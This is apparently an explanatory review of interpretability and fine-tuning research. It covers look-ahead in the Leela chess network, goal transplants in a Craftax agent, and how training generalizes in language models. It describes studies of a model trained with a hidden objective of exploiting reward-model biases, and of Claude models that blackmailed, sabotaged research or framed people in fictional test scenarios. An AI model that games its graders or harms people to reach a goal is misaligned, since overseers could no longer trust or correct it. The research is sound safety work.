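The Sokoban networks mostly followed the routes they planned, but a chess network sometimes computes part of a winning line and then plays a losing move instead.

### How Leela picks a move

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program. It normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search algorithm, which tries sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Researchers can switch off the search and let the network choose a move after processing the board once. The network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

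The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in each of its 15 layers. Attention heads in each layer copy information between squares. The policy output then scores every legal move using the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, then converts the scores into probabilities. A second output, the value estimate, gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

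Both outputs learned from games that Leela played against itself with the search on. The policy learned to predict how often the search would try each move, and the value estimate learned to predict the game's result. The network could have come to match the search by looking ahead itself, or by learning which moves usually turn out well in each kind of position.

### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence that the chess network Leela looks ahead, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

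They then made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the changed square and the first move's landing square, the next most influential square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37.

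One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

A large stock of memorized patterns could explain some of this. A network that recognized "knight to g6 with a rook ready to reach h4" as a winning pattern would also need information about h4. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position.

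### Looking further ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth turns. Probes still predicted the seventh move's destination square better than chance, but with low accuracy. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves, which suggests that the network reuses the same mechanism at different distances.

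The mechanism depends heavily on the position. The same head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't.

In 609 further puzzles, Leela was roughly evenly split between two good first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. We would expect this if the network compares lines, but disrupting one of two memorized patterns would have the same effect. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. If the results of both studies have a probability of 0.8 under look-ahead and 0.3 under memorized patterns, they favour look-ahead by a little less than 3 to 1.

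### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked what move the network would choose if it stopped early. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy output. They number the layers from 0 to 14. In a tournament between the resulting players, ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

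Although play improved overall, the network often ranked the right move first in a middle layer but a different move first in the final layer. They call such cases forgotten puzzles. In a later revision of the paper, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only difficult puzzles with forced replies, so these totals don't show how often forgetting happens. Their figures for a broader set of 10,000 puzzles imply that the network forgot roughly 450 of them.

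Some forgetting could be due to chance, because the correct move has many opportunities to rank first before the last layer. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles they could test this way. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

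They also tested whether the correct move depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found, along with a similar one in layer 13, knocked the move out of first place in 44.4 per cent of these puzzles. Cutting one other strong connection in each head did so in only 7.5 per cent. The information can take other paths, so 44.4 per cent may understate how often the correct move depended on look-ahead. The finding doesn't cover all 8,648 forgotten puzzles, because in more than half of them the correct move had already lost first place by layer 13.

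### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move leaves Black losing by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The table shows the probabilities of three queen moves.

| Policy read after | Capture on f1 (wins) | Capture on h2 (loses) | Move to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
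| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The correct move has the highest probability from layer 0 onward. At layer 0, however, the queen's four possible captures together receive 98 per cent of the probability, and three of them lose. A crude habit of capturing with the queen would produce the same probabilities, so this early lead is not evidence of look-ahead.

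In layer 12, the winning capture's probability rises to 88.3 per cent and that of the losing capture on h2 falls to 3.3, as we'd expect if information about later moves had reached the first move's square. The last two layers then reverse the choice, giving a total of 75 per cent to three quiet moves that had each stayed at or below 1 per cent through layer 12. Some look-ahead still affects the output, because cutting the connection in layer 12 lowers the correct move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

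### What the value estimate adds

Leela's own value estimate favours the position after the correct move in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The value estimate has an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers play each move and give the network the new board, which leaves one less move to work out. The result therefore does not by itself show that one part of the network computes the right answer and another part fails to use it.

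On the original board, the two outputs largely agree. In the queen puzzle, the value estimate of Black's chance of winning rises from 1.4 per cent before the capture to 99.8 per cent after it. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the average estimate rises from 21.6 per cent before the correct move to 75.6 per cent after it. The 97.0 per cent therefore shows that the network can detect the win after the first move, but not that it had detected the win when it selected its move.

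### Steering away from safe play

In forgotten puzzles, 98.3 per cent of the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, and measured it with scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose evaluation has separate terms for things like king safety and threats. A layer's preference for a term c is

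Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c now),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose one move improves the safety score by 20 points and the only other move lowers it by 30. A layer that gives them equal probability has a preference of −5, and one that gives the safe move 75 per cent has a preference of 7.5. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

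The researchers then used ordinary games to find the direction in layer 13's activations that most increased the preference for reducing threats. They pushed the activations the opposite way, choosing the strength of this edit on the broader set of puzzles. The edit recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that appeared in both sets. On the broader set, the edited network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random directions helped much less.

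This is good evidence that something related to caution causes many of the failures. But with the edit, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the broader set that it hadn't solved at any layer, compared with 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones. So besides uncovering solutions that the network had already found, the edit makes bold moves more likely in general, and bold moves are usually right in puzzles. The researchers found that favouring captures, checks and sacrifices explained only part of the effect. They haven't identified how the network's weights implement the preference.

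### Three explanations for the override

The policy and the value estimate may have learned from different targets, as in CoinRun, where the two outputs favoured different places, but this explains very little here. Sandmann and colleagues tested it by running Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle. The policy's training target would have given the correct move an average probability of 93.1 per cent, so a policy that matched its target would have solved nearly all the puzzles. The two outputs also agree on the original board.

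The researchers favour another explanation, that the network learned a sensible prior and misapplied it to rare positions. Most sacrifices in chess are bad, and positions like these probably never came up in training. The final layer, which often removes the correct move in forgotten puzzles, also raises the network's rating by about 600 points. After layer 13, the correct move ranks first in only 76.7 per cent of the puzzles that the full network solves.

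The remaining explanation is that context-bound heuristics override the result of look-ahead. This is compatible with the previous explanation, because a habit of avoiding risk can be right on average. Either way, search and learned preferences coexist in one network, and the search doesn't always decide the output. A researcher who found only the look-ahead mechanism would mispredict the network's move in the queen puzzle, and someone who saw only the wrong move might conclude that the network hadn't looked ahead.

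The override is weak evidence against a unified objective. A network that ranked outcomes only by its chance of winning would also have good reason to avoid sacrifices if its look-ahead was unreliable. Suppose the override has a probability of 0.4 for such a network and 0.5 for one in which risky moves trigger a cautious habit. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, which barely favours the habit. The override is stronger evidence against the simpler idea that the goal of a network's search process explains everything the network does.

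A tester could tell the two networks apart by collecting positions from ordinary games in which layer 12 favours a sacrifice, and using a strong chess program to check which sacrifices work. If most of them fail, the caution in the last layers is justified on average. Among the sacrifices that work, the tester could then compare how often the network rejects quick wins and slow ones. Cruz found that look-ahead is weaker for distant moves, so a network that weighs its look-ahead against a prior should reject fewer of the quick wins. A network with a habit triggered by the sacrifice itself should reject both about equally often.

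## What targeted fine-tuning changes and what it leaves alone

Sandmann and colleagues made the chess network play more boldly in thousands of positions with one edit to its activations. Fine-tuning allows a similar test on models whose internals nobody understands well enough to edit. The tester fine-tunes a model to change one of its preferences in one context, then measures that preference in contexts left out of the training. If one ranking guides all the model's choices, the training should change every choice that depends on that preference. If separate heuristics produce the choices, most of the change should appear in contexts similar to the training examples.

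### A preference for trains

Suppose a language model books travel. It picks the train over the plane for 20 per cent of business trips, 40 per cent of family holidays and 10 per cent of orchestra tours. We fine-tune it only on business trips until it picks the train for 80 per cent of them. Its odds of picking the train for a business trip rise from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16.

If a single value for train travel feeds into all three kinds of booking, and the choices follow the logistic rule that fitted the maze agents, the odds should rise 16-fold for all three. Under context-weighted goals, train travel might count half as much for orchestras, in which case the log-odds would rise half as far and the odds would rise 4-fold. If the model has separate heuristics, the odds should change only for business trips.

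| Kind of trip | Before | After: one shared value | After: half the weight for orchestras | After: separate heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business trips | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Family holidays | 40% | 91% | 91% | 40% |
| Orchestra tours | 10% | 64% | 31% | 10% |

The fourth column could fit almost any result if the tester chose the weight after seeing the results. To avoid this, the tester could train a second copy to prefer planes and check whether the shift for orchestras is again half as large as the shift for business trips.

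Suppose a large shift in both of the other contexts has a probability of 0.7 under a unified objective and 0.1 under separate heuristics. Seeing the shift then favours a unified objective by 7 to 1, but not seeing it favours heuristics by only 3 to 1. The absence of a shift is weaker evidence because nothing in the training discouraged the old preference on holidays and tours, so a model with a unified objective could earn a perfect training score by learning an exception for business trips.

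### Other reasons for a change to spread

A preference can also spread because the contexts share a surface cue. For example, fine-tuning may have taught the model to favour any option containing the word "train". The tester could check this by describing holidays and tours only by their stations and departure times, so that the model has to recognize a train journey without the word.

Fine-tuning might also do general damage that makes the model's choices more random. All its rates would then drift towards 50 per cent, which in this example would look like a growing preference for trains. The second copy, trained to prefer planes, also helps test for this, because damage would push both copies towards 50 per cent, whereas a shared preference should move them in opposite directions.

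The model might also have adopted a persona. Fine-tuning on train journeys could make it write like an environmentalist, who would recommend trains for orchestras and vegetarian food for the musicians. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work showing that fine-tuning on something as narrow as insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. To detect a persona, the tester could include choices that matter to environmentalists but have nothing to do with travel.

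Fine-tuning may create a shared objective where none existed, and this is the hardest confound to remove. The tester wants to know about the model before fine-tuning but can only measure the spread afterwards. Measuring the rates in all three contexts after each small amount of training should help. If the model already had one value for train travel, the rates should begin to move together, while a new objective would probably take longer to affect holidays and tours. Even then, old preferences can survive alongside new ones, as they did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

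### Weight transplants in Craftax

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush, who worked on the Sokoban probes, looked for a changeable goal in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and it earns reward for completing increasingly complex achievements. Bush chose this game because it might encourage long-term reasoning that the agent could aim at different goals. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights that receives its past and current observations. It trained for a billion steps without a model of the game.

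Bush first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to detect various goals it might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent its goals explicitly. The probes alone don't justify this, because if the observation nearly determines the next goal, a probe on the activations can do little better than a probe on the observation, even if the agent represents the goal. A fairer comparison would use only moments when the observation doesn't settle which goal comes next, for example when the agent needs both coal and wood and both are equally close. The failed steering is better evidence, but Gilg and colleagues'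 Qwen probe also predicted choices well without controlling them, so a usable representation could lie in some other direction.

Bush then fine-tuned the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while heavily penalizing changes to the weights. Bush copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured how much of the new reward this hybrid earned over 1,000 episodes.

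Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the hybrid to do as well as the fully fine-tuned agent. With 50,000 copied weights (1 per cent of the total), one hybrid made torches, another built bridges across water and a third hunted cows.

These numbers partly reflect the method, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that Bush found a setting inside the network that controls the agent's goal. Penalising the absolute size of each weight change encourages training to alter only a few weights. Most of the new rewards were also for things the original game already rewarded once per episode. Fine-tuning therefore mostly had to make familiar behaviour more frequent, which probably takes fewer changes than teaching something new.

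Bush interprets the copied weights as goal-specific reflexes. The agent seemed to have separate sets of weights for particular goals, with no common set that an experimenter could redirect to any goal. Fine-tuning on coal, for example, may only have strengthened heuristics that already led the agent to gather coal. Bush compares these heuristics to shards that activate under certain conditions, and thinks they are unlikely to evaluate actions through long-term planning.

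However, Bush calls the transplants inconclusive on whether the agent contains information about goals that an experimenter could use to control it. The copied weights might compute how much each action helps with a particular goal, in which case copying them would give that goal more influence. The reward totals can't show whether this happened, because an agent that valued dead cows and an agent with a stronger habit of attacking nearby cows would both kill more cows.

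In terms of the train example, Bush measured the change only for business trips. A tester could extend the experiment by putting all the cows on the far side of a river. The agent can build bridges. If a hybrid with the cow-hunting weights built one to reach the cows, and the fine-tuning episodes had contained no such rivers, it would be pursuing its new goal with a skill that the cow reward never trained. A hybrid that had gained only stronger cow-attacking reflexes should stay on the near side. The tester would also need to run the original agent with the cows across a river, in case it crosses anyway.

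### Biases held out of training

Bush suggests that language models may be easier to retarget, since their training text covers so much that they may already have learned goals about almost anything. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, deliberately gave a language model a broad objective and tested how far it generalized. They were replicating a model from an Anthropic exercise in which human teams tried to discover the model's hidden objective.

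The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated graders used in training. The researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 such biases. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite teams.

They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the response that exploited more biases more likely relative to the other. The pairs covered 46 of the biases. The researchers held out five others by removing any example in which a classifier found that one of the five had been, or could have been, exploited. They used the remaining bias in a separate stage.

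The test set had 100 questions for each of five trained biases and the five held-out ones. In each question, exploiting the bias would be clearly inappropriate, like adding chocolate to a hummus recipe. DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more.

Shared surface cues are a poor explanation because the biases cover very different subjects. Learning to add chocolate to recipes would not by itself lead a model to ask about football teams. But the model had already read about the held-out biases in documents that named the action each one rewards, so it could have simply recalled those actions, as Højmark and colleagues' models could have. Recall would still be broader than a separate habit for each bias.

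A further test reduced the role of memory by introducing new biases in the prompt. The model saw several news articles, one of which revealed a reward model's preference, such as for bullet points. It then answered a question about a different article. The researchers compared how often it followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model and when the article attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician. Training the Llama model increased this difference only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In a version built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points. So the Llama model's disposition clearly extended to biases it had read about in training, but hardly, if at all, to biases introduced in the prompt.

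The result for held-out biases also depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate high-scoring responses instead of using pairs of responses, it exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out biases less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where the response ignored a held-out bias that could have applied, so imitating those responses would teach the model to ignore that bias. DPO avoids this problem because it learns from the difference between two responses, and usually both ignored the bias. A flaw in the data can therefore stop a change from spreading, regardless of the model's internal structure.

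The researchers also found some internal evidence of a common mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features, and examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active when the model quoted a country's population, added unnecessary decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote, all of which exploit biases. It was also active on the documents describing the biases. But the feature might only respond to something being out of place in a reply. A stronger test would be to suppress it and check whether the model stopped exploiting held-out biases but still answered normally.

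The researchers described every bias to this model, generated many of the training responses with a prompt to maximize the reward model's score, and scored each response by the number of biases it exploited. This made a general policy of exploiting biases the obvious thing to learn, so the model can't show how often ordinary training produces a broad objective. It is more useful as a positive control, because it shows that testing on held-out cases can detect a broad disposition when there is good reason to expect one.

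### Ethical advice and test-like dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Anthropic's models to behave better. In its main tests, a model was in charge of a task in a fictional company and had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average.

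The researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI did not take the unethical option, but this had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses using extra instructions, such as to act transparently and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethical reasons for a decision more often, and training on them worked much better.

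Another dataset consisted of ordinary conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. The model had no tools and no decision of its own to make.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Text used (tokens) | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good choices only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with better reasons | 30 million | 3% |
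| Test-like dilemmas, with better reasons, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The methods differed more on an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

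Both kinds of training started from the same model, so the difference between the two results must come largely from the training. The results therefore don't clearly show whether the model had heuristics or a unified objective. The model could easily score well on the test-like dilemmas by learning how to behave in that kind of scene, so the training's failure to spread to the audits is weak evidence about how Sonnet 4 was organized beforehand.

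The spread from advice to action is more informative, because a separate heuristic for giving advice should have had little effect on what the model did when it could blackmail someone itself. A control also makes it unlikely that general damage or shared format explains the improvement. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests, nearly as often as with no further training. The conversations still had the same format and covered the same sorts of dilemmas, so the improvement must have come from the content of the advice.

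The behavior that spread might still come from a persona rather than a ranking of outcomes. In one of the tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, then acted the way AI characters tend to act in its earlier training text. A randomly chosen name doesn't change the consequences, so a model that ranked outcomes the same way everywhere should behave the same whatever the name. The exception would be a model whose single objective is to play the character in the prompt, a possibility that Gemma's personas also left open.

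The results of training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of well-behaved AIs fit the persona explanation too. This training reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. After such training, models answered differently when asked about their own beliefs than when asked about Claude's, and Claude Opus 4.5 did too. If the training had changed one set of values underlying every character, we would expect the answers to be closer.

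Another of the study's findings fits context-bound heuristics better. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour in tests where models had tools largely to this. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training chats. The tools were useless for the users' requests, yet the models improved slightly faster on the tests. This suggests that some of the good behaviour had depended on incidental features of a chat, such as the absence of tools. Because the system prompts changed too, the tool descriptions may not account for all of the speed-up.

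### How often alignment training spreads

Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the methods that generalized best, so their successes don't show how well fine-tuning usually generalizes. Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if broad changes are possible but require unusually good training data. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, though, and a count of how many attempts changed behaviour broadly and how many didn't would be better evidence.

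Results also vary between models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved behaviour broadly. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, which also improved in subject areas left out of the training and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a bad persona. They found much weaker effects in two other models, and suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

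The second explanation is a problem for any test of this kind. If the model already behaved well almost every time, a change that did spread can look negligible in percentage points. The same shift would be much easier to see in held-out cases where the model behaved well closer to 50 per cent of the time before fine-tuning.
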